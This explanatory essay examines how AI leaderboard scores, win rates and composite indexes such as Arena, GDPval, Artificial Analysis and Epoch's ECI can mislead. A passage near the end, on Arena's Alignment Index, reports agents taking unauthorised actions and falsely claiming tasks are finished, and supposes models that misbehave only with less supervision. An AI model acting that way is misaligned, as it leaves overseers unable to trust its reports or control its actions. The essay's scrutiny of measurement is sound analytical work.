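The chart doesn't show real degradation well either. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that a score fitted to all votes in one batch doesn't adapt when the data change. If a model has 20,000 votes and then becomes 50 points worse, another 5,000 votes will lower its score by only about 10 points. Arena also reaches the models through the companies' developer APIs, according to the chart's notes, so a company could weaken its consumer app without affecting the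 Arena score.

Someone who suspects that a model has changed could compare the votes between it and a set of open-weight models from before and after the supposed change. If it did worse against all of them while their scores relative to each other stayed the same, a change in the model would be a plausible explanation. A more direct test would be to ask the model the same set of questions every day, and the answers could show the day something changed.

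### Was progress slow between March and November 2026?

In March 2026, the best score on Arena's text board was 1,503, according to Stanford HAI. In November it was 1,527. That 24-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 53%.

In this case, comparing the two tables seems to be sound. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March, and the same model, on its "High" setting, still has 1,503 points in Arena's November table. The gap between the best models of March and November is therefore 24 points whether a reader uses both tables or only the November one. In everyday chat, voters only slightly preferred November's best model to March's.

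Whether the rise of 3 points a month in 2026 was unusually slow depends on the earlier record, which is easy to misread. Arena reports that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later, and presents this as "the march of progress". *What is LMArena actually measuring*, an essay by a reader of the leaderboard, treats the scores as a measure of AI growth that rises in a straight line with time, though it notes that the method has changed. The rise Arena reports averages about 15 points a month, which would make the 2026 rate look like a sharp slowdown.

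But the starting point is misleading, because the first table used a different method and left out GPT-4, which was already available. In Arena's mid-November table, the top model is about 250 points above one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4, an average gain of roughly 6 points a month since 2023. Gains in 2026 were about half as fast as that average. This is a rough estimate, since the margin of error on the top score is about 10 points.

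This is evidence of slower progress in what the text board measures, which is preference in everyday chat. A model that did as well as its predecessor on 93% of prompts and won every vote on the other 7% would gain only 24 points. If those 7% were the hardest problems users brought to the site, a small rise in the score could reflect a large rise in ability. A new model's possible lead is also limited when the old one already answers most questions well. If voters were evenly split on two-thirds of prompts, a model that won all the rest would lead by 120 points.

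Anthropic's results show how much improvement the text score can leave out. On the November text board, Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February, has 1,503 points. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,502, and Anthropic's highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1,507. A gain of only 4 points in nine months suggests almost no progress. Yet around the same time, Fable 5.2 ranked first on Arena's agent index. When Arena revised its Steerability score in September, it noted that the newest leading models need correction less often than others.

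Prices also fell while the top score barely moved. In the November table, a typical task costs 7 cents with Claude Opus 4.6 on its "High" setting. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which joined the table in September, scores 5 points lower and costs about 1 cent. A business that answers millions of customer questions may well care more about getting nearly the quality of March's best model for about a seventh of the price than about another 24 points at the top.

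## What does a "win rate" leave unsaid?

A win rate means little until its publisher names the opponent, the judge, the tasks and the way of counting ties. It still seems to need less explanation than a rating, since a model with a 60% win rate presumably won 60 comparisons out of 100.

### One record, four win rates

Suppose a model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 25. Its publisher could report any of these figures:

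| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only outright wins count | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Ties are left out | 45 of 70 | 64% |
| "Wins or ties" | 75 of 100 | 75% |

The way ties are counted also changes the score that two equally good models receive. If they tie in 30% of their comparisons, each scores 35% when only outright wins count and 65% when ties count as wins. Each scores 50% if a tie counts as half a win or if ties are excluded.

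Any of the four is acceptable if readers know which one is used. *Model Rankings*, a table from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, shows how briefly this can be explained. Each cell gives one model's win rate against one named opponent, with the note "ties excluded", and a second table gives the number of comparisons behind each cell.

### A fixed opponent

Producing win rates takes the fewest comparisons when every model is compared with the same opponent. Xu and colleagues point out that a new model on a leaderboard of 20 would otherwise have to face all 19 others instead of one.

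In AlpacaEval, which dates from 2023, a model answers 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each answer with one that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave to the same instruction. In the version that Xu and colleagues studied, GPT-4 Turbo was also the standard judge, so it compared other models' answers with its own.

This win rate is an average of probabilities, not a count of wins. For each instruction, the judge produces a probability that the new model's answer is better. If that probability were 60% for every instruction, the win rate would be 60%, although a simple count of wins would give 100%.

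AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. To correct for this, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled win rate in 2024, which, much like Arena's style control, predicts what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. The result looks like an ordinary percentage of wins, but it describes a hypothetical comparison.

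AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, from an online textbook on training language models, lists it among the standard tests from the period when AI judges came into use. It compares each model with one from late 2023, which today's leading models would presumably beat so often that their win rates would hardly differ.

#### Why the best model makes a poor opponent

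Arena-Hard has the same design but harder prompts. Version 2.0 has 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing tasks, all from Arena's users. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) tested how much Arena-Hard's rankings depend on the fixed opponent, which the paper calls an "anchor". "Reference model" is clearer here, because a different opponent can change the order of the models, while the anchor of a rating scale only moves the zero.

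The researchers had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on every prompt, for 866,250 judgments in all. They treated each model in turn as the reference, ranking the models using only the comparisons that involved it. They then checked how well each resulting ranking agreed with the ranking from all the pairs and with Arena's ranking from human votes.

Models from the middle of the ranking made the best references, and those at the top and bottom made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group, was the worst reference. These results are awkward for benchmark makers, who often choose a very strong or very weak model because it seems a natural standard.

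On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Comparing the other models with o3 on those prompts showed that o3 was strong, but not which of its rivals was better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the models get different verdicts against the reference. An average of 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the best reference on this measure. A lower share means a benchmark needs more prompts. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with o3 as the reference, and about 1,010 with o3 Mini. Arena-Hard has 750, so it can't reliably separate models this close even with a good reference. For a 60–40 difference, 750 prompts are plenty with either reference.

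The choice of reference had a large effect on the rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best reference put about 78% of pairs of models in the same order as Arena's voters did, and the worst put 69%. With a weaker judge, GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 75% and 60%, where random guessing would give 50%. When the researchers used all the pairs and changed only the judge, agreement ranged from 67% to 76%. The choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, although benchmark makers usually give it much less attention.

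These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers picked the best and worst of 22 references after seeing the results, so some of the difference must be luck. But the same pattern appeared with all five judges and with AlpacaEval's instructions, and the saturation of o3's results is a good explanation for it. A poor reference also adds to the problem of non-transitive AI judges, because it loses information even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

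Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a reference from the middle of the table and reporting how many prompts were informative. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the worst choices of reference. But the middle of the table moves up as models improve, so the reference has to change from time to time.

### The whole field as the opponent

Another approach is to count every other model on the board as an opponent. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022, and *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter version a year later. Both ranked models this way, by "mean win rate".

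A mean win rate compares models' test scores rather than pairs of answers. Each model takes the same tests and "wins" against another model on a test if it scores higher. Its win rate on that test is the share of the other models it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average across all the tests. This avoids averaging scores in different units, but it makes a model's result depend on which other models are on the leaderboard.

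Suppose models A and B take two tests. A wins the first and B wins the second, so each has a mean win rate of 50%. Then a third model, C, joins the board. C beats only B, and only on the first test:

| Model | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 | Mean score | Mean win rate before C | Mean win rate after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 50% | 75% |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 50% | 50% |
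| C | 75 | 60 | 67.5 | – | 25% |

A now beats both rivals on the first test and one of two on the second, for an average of 75%. B beats neither on the first test and both on the second, for an average of 50%. A has moved from a tie to a clear lead, although neither A nor B has changed or been retested. If C had instead beaten only A, and only on the second test, B would have taken the lead.

The same thing happens in elections under the Borda count, which gives candidates a point for every rival a voter ranks below them, so the presence of a losing candidate can determine which of the others wins. On a leaderboard, a company could in principle improve its main model's position by entering a weaker one that beats a competitor's model on a few tests.

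When Stanford CRFM introduced the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in March 2025, it ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate. It explained that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models it is compared with, and can shift when a small difference in test scores reverses the order of two models. Later leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025), kept the new method.

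The switch can make a real difference. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published the scores of 11 models on five tests of how well they work with very long texts. The table below lists the five models with the highest mean scores, along with the mean win rate each would have had against all the other models, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% |
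| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

GPT-4.1 leads either way, but GPT-4.1 mini falls from second to fifth, swapping places with Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick's second place also depends on the weaker models. If the board had only these five models, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie at 45%.

Small differences in score can also change a win rate a lot, which is why CRFM worried about them. On one test, GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, just behind Maverick at 0.215 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.216. If it had scored 0.217, it would have beaten both, raising its mean win rate from 92% to 96% but its mean score by less than 0.001. Each test had only 100 questions, so a difference of 0.003 could easily be due to chance.

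CRFM's change to a mean score removed the dependence on rivals, but it brought back the problem of how to combine scores from different tests. All 11 models scored between 0.11 and 0.18 on a test of summarising novels, so that test hardly affects how they compare by mean score, though it counts as much as any other in the mean win rate.

### A human opponent

A win rate against people is easier to understand than one against GPT-4 Turbo, but it is also easier to read too much into. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For the main results, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's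 on 220 of these tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, with graders rating its work better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The news site Axios reported this figure correctly in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) and wrote that the leading models were "approaching parity with human professionals on many tasks". OpenAI's next major result came in December 2025, when *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 70.9% for that model and described it as performing "at or above a human expert level". In an updated set of results, the top model scores about 74%.

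#### Wins, or wins and ties

All these headline figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model at 50% lost more often than it won if there were any ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, which means the expert's work was better in the other 52.4% of comparisons. If a tenth of all comparisons were ties, the model won about 38% and lost about 52%, a wider gap than readers would infer from the 47.6% alone.

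GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons and won or tied the other 70.9%. It therefore won more often than it lost unless more than about 42% were ties, which seems unlikely. OpenAI's statement that the model "outperforms" professionals is probably right for these tasks, but the share of tasks on which it did so is lower than 70.9%.

The two ways of counting are easy to confuse. Patwardhan and colleagues define a model's win rate in their appendix as how often graders rate its work better than the expert's, and they report 39.0% for GPT-5. In the GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI reports 38.8% for GPT-5 but labels it "wins or ties". Adding ties can't lower a win rate, so if both figures describe the same comparisons, one label must be wrong. The 39.0% probably includes ties. The paper's main text also has a slip in the model's favour, following the 47.6% with the statement that models matched or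 beat the experts in "just over half the tasks".

"Wins or ties" is still the right measure for some purposes. A manager deciding whether to use a model's draft mainly wants to know how often it will be at least as good as an employee's.

#### Parity on a task and parity in a job

Even a true 50–50 result would show parity only on the tasks in GDPval, which are self-contained pieces of computer work with full instructions. They leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out more of the context, GPT-5 did worse. Models also did worse on tasks that take people longer.

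Win rates also vary by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on slide presentations and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text. This is partly because different occupations produce different files. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that Claude stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its formatting more carefully raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. Someone who needs correct calculations more than attractive slides might prefer the model with the lower win rate.

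Disagreement between judges also pulls win rates towards 50%, which makes a model that is well behind look closer to parity. Two experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. If there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better work with the same probability, 71% agreement implies that this probability is about 82%. A model whose work was better on every task would then have a win rate of only about 82%, and one whose work was always worse would still have about 18%.

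A win rate also counts all losses equally. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, that is nearly 2 catastrophic results in every 100 tasks. The researchers didn't grade the experts' failures in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse this is than human work. An employer would want to know how often catastrophic failures happen, and a higher win rate would not necessarily mean fewer of them.

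Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time such a win rate would save. An average task took an expert 404 minutes. The expert could instead ask GPT-5, spend 109 minutes reviewing the result, and do the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With a 39% win rate, the expert would have to redo 61% of tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The total, including about 4 minutes for the model, is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times as fast as the expert, but checking and redoing its work would take up most of the time saved. With a 70.9% win rate and the same review time, the total would fall to about 230 minutes, a saving of more than 40%.

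### When a win rate is the clearer label

When a report supplies the missing details, a win rate is often easier to understand than a rating. It is a frequency, so readers can interpret it without a formula. A win rate of zero means the model won nothing, so no one can make a lead look larger or smaller by moving the scale's starting point, as can happen with percentages of Arena scores.

A win rate can also be good evidence of progress if the opponent doesn't change. On GDPval, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and GPT-5.2, released four months later, scored 70.9%. Both figures count ties in the same way, and the professionals had already finished the work that the models' output was compared with. If OpenAI also used the same tasks and grading for both, the share of comparisons that its models lost to professionals fell from 61% to 29%. This is a large improvement at well-specified office work, and it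 would be hard to see in a rating that only compares models with each other.

A win rate against human experts stops being useful once models win nearly every time. Patwardhan and colleagues write that their measure has no upper limit, because they could replace the experts with increasingly strong models. That would keep the test difficult, but a 60% win rate against last year's best model would measure something different from a 60% win rate against an experienced accountant. A chart that joined the two would show a sudden drop in ability even though the models had not become worse.

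## What does a composite index measure?

A composite index measures how well models do on a set of tests. Its maker chooses the tests and how much each one counts toward the overall score. Names such as "Intelligence Index" suggest that the score measures a single quality that exists apart from those choices.

A change in the proportions can be enough to reverse the order of two models. FrontierCode 2.0 is a test in which models change real software projects, and the grading asks whether the person maintaining the project would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science is a test of scientific research tasks on a computer's command line. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the first and 59% on the second, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42% and 63%. An index made from only these two tests could rank the models either way:

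| Weight on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 50% and 50% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 40% and 60% | 53.8 | 54.6 |

A software company might prefer the weights in the first row, and a laboratory those in the last. If one model had led on both tests, it would have ranked first under any weights, but the best models seldom have such a consistent leader. Of the nine tests that Artificial Analysis used that month, Opus 5.5 led three, and five other models led the remaining six.

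### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The current index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
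| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions (10% for accuracy and 5% for not making up answers); HLE-Diamond, expert-level questions (10%) |

Eight of the nine tests produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating, which the company converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%, and at a weight of 15% it adds 9.8 points to the model's index score. The company fixes this contribution when it adds a model to the index, so that later changes in the ratings don't alter earlier index scores.

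Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, publishes the category scores separately, which makes the last step, averaging them, easy to follow. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. These scores average 26.05, and the model's official total was 26.0.

A score of zero would mean failing every task, making up an answer whenever the model didn't know one, and having an AA-Briefcase rating of 500 or less. The 500 cutoff is a convention. If the company subtracted nothing from the rating before dividing by 2,000, every model within the range would gain 3.75 index points. The ratio of Opus 5.5's score (58) to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's (32) would then fall from 1.8 to 1.7, and neither ratio measures how much more intelligent Opus 5.5 is.

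The index's unit is a weighted percentage point. A model can gain one index point by solving 4 more of the 40 physics problems, by getting 300 more of the 3,000 factual questions right, or by raising its AA-Briefcase rating by 133. These gains count equally because of the index's weights, but they may not represent equal amounts of intelligence.

Artificial Analysis calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" but acknowledges that it may not suit every use. The index consists mainly of text tasks in English, and the company reports on other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately. It also publishes indexes for particular professions. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists a weight of 30% for AA-Briefcase and 25% for business knowledge in the finance and accounting index. Setting weights by profession is sensible, and it also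 means that "intelligence" is measured differently for an accountant than for a general reader.

#### One model, three scores

The company revises the index often, and the revisions can change scores more than a new model does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, just as a series of these revisions began.

| Index version | GPT-6 Astra's score | Lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
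|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, until 4 September | 61 | About the same score |
| 4.2, announced 4 September | – | 4 points |
| 4.3, by 9 September | 53 | 6 points |
| 5.0, announced 27 October | 57 | – |

The score of 61 comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page about the model at its highest reasoning setting. OODA Loop's news brief *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves Artificial Analysis' first verdict, that the model used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol "for similar performance". By 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a 6-point gain over the same predecessor. Readers who saw only one of these accounts would disagree about whether OpenAI had hardly improved its model or made a substantial advance.

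Part of the change came from version 4.3 replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 59.1% on the new test and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this 19.2-point gap accounts for almost 2 points of the 6-point lead.

One good reason to revise an index is that a test no longer separates the leading models once nearly all of them get nearly every question right. In announcing version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back changes to keep the index stable, but models were now improving too fast to wait. It removed a science test that had become too easy and doubled the share of the index based on private questions or answers, which companies can't train their models on. But harder tests lower scores. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 arrived in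 January. The physics test in version 5.0 leaves out 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that could solve only those 30 would have scored 43% on the full set of 70 and would now score zero.

Version 5.0 also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Two tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for about 7 of the 12. The new figure may be the better estimate, especially if open models had trained more heavily for the old public tests, but the increase is not evidence that open models fell behind during October. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet released its weights. The gap was 26 points when counting only open models that people could download.

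These changes affect anyone who uses the index as an ingredient in something else. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe an index of AI risk that combines a safety score, s, with the Artificial Analysis score, c:

overall score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The order of the models can change a good deal with the weight w, and Emmerson and colleagues built a slider for w so that users could see this. But the formula also treats c as a position on a fixed scale from 0 to 100. With w at one half, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 61 gets an overall score of 56. If its capability score drops to 53, its overall score rises to 61. GPT-6 Astra's capability score was revised from 61 to 53 in September, so the revision alone could have made the model look 5 points safer.

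Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 of its main index to track capability over time. Old scores remain a problem for people who used the main index for that purpose. On 2 November, Raschka's gallery, which stores every score with its version and date, had version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models with pages on the company's site. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on global trends, replaced the main index with one from Epoch AI in its chart of the AI race because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models.

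### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI designed its index, usually called the ECI, to remain usable as tests are replaced. A simple average falls when a harder test is added. The ECI estimates how hard each test is, so a low score on a hard test needn't lower a model's position. Epoch describes a version that combines 41 benchmarks and requires each model to have results on at least four of them.

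The method is related to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one with 145 should score 73%, and one with 155 should score 95%. The curve of score against capability is nearly straight in the middle and flattens as scores approach 0% or 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as the simplest framework that could work.

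The software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the recorded scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. If one model scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one, the new test must be harder. A later model that scores 80% on the new test then ranks above the first, even if it was never tested on the old one. The method resembles a Bradley–Terry rating, with tests in place of opponents.

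On Arena, the factor of 400 fixes the unit of the scale, so only the zero has to be chosen. Epoch AI has to choose both for the ECI, so it gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If the two models had raw scores of 1 and 3, each raw unit would become 10 points. The Celsius scale similarly assigns fixed values to the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI tells readers that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, and says it may revisit the two reference values.

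When Epoch adds a benchmark or a model, it recalculates everything, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. These shifts are much smaller than a drop from 61 to 53. The ECI's formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so the index excludes evidence from Elo-style leaderboards, such as Arena's leaderboard for building websites.

Although its name refers to "capabilities", the index reports a single one. Epoch compares it to an IQ test, intended to capture a broad ability that is useful in many tasks. Epoch's own figures for particular fields show that a general score can conceal which model is stronger in a given field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a general ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the version calculated from software engineering benchmarks,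 so a software company that relied on the general index would have chosen the weaker model for its purpose.

### When has progress sped up?

Claims about the speed of progress require a stronger assumption about the scale than claims about order. If AI gained 10 points in each of two years, a reader can conclude that progress was steady only by assuming that the scale has equal intervals, so that 10 points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on it.

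Suppose the best model's score rises by 10 points every year. Someone else prefers a scale on which every 5 of those points doubles the number:

| Year | First scale | Gain | Second scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 140 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 | 64 | 48 |

Both scales rank the models identically, but progress is steady on the first and accelerates every year on the second. Real charts differ in this way. The research organisation METR publishes a time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that time horizon. A straight line on Epoch's chart would therefore curve steeply upward on a chart of METR's time horizon in hours.

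Epoch defends its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. A particular slope has no meaning by itself, but a steeper slope indicates faster progress and a shallower one indicates slower progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI.

The formula gives the claim some meaning, because on any one benchmark a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever on the scale it occurs. With a slope of 0.2, the factor is about 7.4. The formula is also convenient because it describes many different tests with one simple curve.

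But Epoch assumed the shape of that curve. If it replaced every capability value with the number in the table's second scale and adjusted the formula to match, the spacing between models would change but the predicted benchmark scores would be exactly the same. Benchmark results therefore couldn't show which version was right. "Linear" describes the scale that makes Epoch's formula simple, so equal steps on it may not be equal amounts of intelligence or equally hard to achieve.

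Epoch acknowledges that companies can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models' abilities. If companies began to do this more, the index's trend line would steepen even if models were improving at the same rate on everything else. The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis has the same problem, since the company's *AI Trends* describes it as another estimate based on item response theory.

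Some claims about speed survive any smooth stretching of the scale:

- A sudden change of pace remains visible. If the yearly gain jumps from 10 points to 20 when the best model is at 150, the line has a corner there. Stretching the scale makes both sides steeper or shallower by the same factor at that point, so progress just after the corner is still twice as fast as just before it.
- One company can be faster than another over the same stretch. If it went from 140 to 150 in six months and a rival took a year, the rival was slower, whatever those 10 points are worth.
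- The length of a lead needs only dates and the order of models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

This favours the kind of acceleration that the Rosetta Stone paper set out to detect, in which the pace changes at a single breakpoint. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concedes that real accelerations might be more continuous and would need other methods. A gradual acceleration is also the kind that a different scale could turn into a straight line, so better detection methods alone would not be enough.

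### Arena's agent scores and their names

Agent Arena, which Arena launched on 4 June 2026, ranks models by what happens when people use them as agents. It uses signals beyond votes, such as whether users download the files, express disapproval or try again. The overall figure is the net improvement over a baseline, expressed as a percentage, so both its zero point and its size depend on that baseline.

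The separate signals can have more natural units, but Arena revised two of them in the autumn. Arena kept the name "Steerability" when it changed that score on 30 September to cover every turn it can judge, and not only those that follow a correction. Suppose model A makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16 of them as soon as the user objects. Model B makes 4 mistakes and fixes 3. Under the old definition, A wins by 80% to 75%. If the score is simply the share of turns that need no correction, B wins by 96% to 80%. (Arena's actual formula also penalises repeated corrections more heavily.)

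The new score is more useful to someone choosing an agent, but its name fits less well. People normally call something steerable if it responds to steering. A model that rarely makes mistakes, but ignores the user when it does, could now score well on Steerability.

Arena handled the other signal better. "Bash Recovery" measured how many turns a model needed to recover after an error in Bash, a program for running typed commands. It covered only sessions with an error, and counted any later command that worked as a recovery, even one unrelated to the error. On 12 October Arena began to measure failures per command instead and renamed the signal "Bash Reliability". On the old measure, a model that fails on 20 of 200 commands but always recovers on the next turn would score better than one that fails on 2 of 200 but takes three turns to recover. The new measure would reverse their order.

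Arena also changed how it detects failures, and many models' scores shifted. Its old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed some real errors, so an AI judge now assesses each command. Readers can at least tell from the new name that the two sets of scores measure different things, which they can't tell from a chart of Steerability. In both cases Arena promised to publish recalculated older scores, which would allow a fair comparison.

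Between these two revisions, on 8 October, Arena introduced its Alignment Index. The announcement describes it as a measure of "agent reliability" based on failures in real sessions, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". Each kind of failure has a natural zero, which is a session without any. Combining them into one index requires deciding how many false attributions are as bad as one unauthorised action, and the announcement doesn't give that number. If Arena later added a new kind of failure, every model could look less aligned without behaving any differently.

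"Alignment" also covers more than "reliability". AI researchers generally use it to mean that a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, including in untested situations. A low failure rate in ordinary sessions is useful evidence of alignment, but it does little to rule out a model that would behave badly only with more power or less supervision. "Deceptive completion" has a similar problem if it means reporting a task as finished when it isn't. A record of the session can show that the report was false, but it is much harder to tell whether the model was deceiving the user or had made a mistake.

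### Level on an index, far apart at work

Two models with the same index score can differ in ways that matter a lot to customers. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 did better on office projects and scientific programming, while GPT-6 Astra did better on command-line tasks and business software. The average index task cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

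In November 2026, Epoch AI found a larger difference between two newer models that were roughly level on the ECI. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

The two results are compatible. The ECI summarises performance on benchmarks, and a model can offset weakness in one field with strength in another, as GPT-6 Astra did with mathematics. Epoch's work also requires judgment about what is worth investigating and which findings matter, and that judgment is hard to test with a benchmark that has fixed answers. The tasks came from a single research organisation, so a bank or a law firm might find a smaller gap or prefer the other model. An index can help such a firm choose three or four models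 to try, but a trial on its own work is better evidence about which to buy.

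## What does it mean to give a model a human rating or a human task length?

A human-equivalent score is expressed in human terms, so it seems to need less explanation than a point on a composite index. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most readers know roughly what a human intern can do, but a system that matches interns on one kind of task may be much better or worse at the rest of the job.

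### Chess engines and chess players

Chess programs have had ratings on the human scale for decades. Stockfish 6, a program from 2015, was rated about 3300, while Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014. The usual formula turns that 418-point gap into an expected score of 92% for the program.

That figure is hard to check because engines earn their ratings against other engines and almost never play rated games against people. The engine and human lists use the same formula and similar-looking numbers, but very few games fix the distance between them. If every engine's rating were 200 points lower, the predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen would drop to 78%. If every engine's rating were 200 points higher, Stockfish's expected score would be 97%.

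The ranking of engines above humans is much more reliable than the size of the rating gap. Computers beat reigning world champions in matches in 1997 and 2006, and engines have improved a great deal since then. A rating of 3300 therefore supports the claim that an engine is stronger than any human, but not that it is 418 points stronger than Carlsen.

### A contest rating for a model that missed the contest

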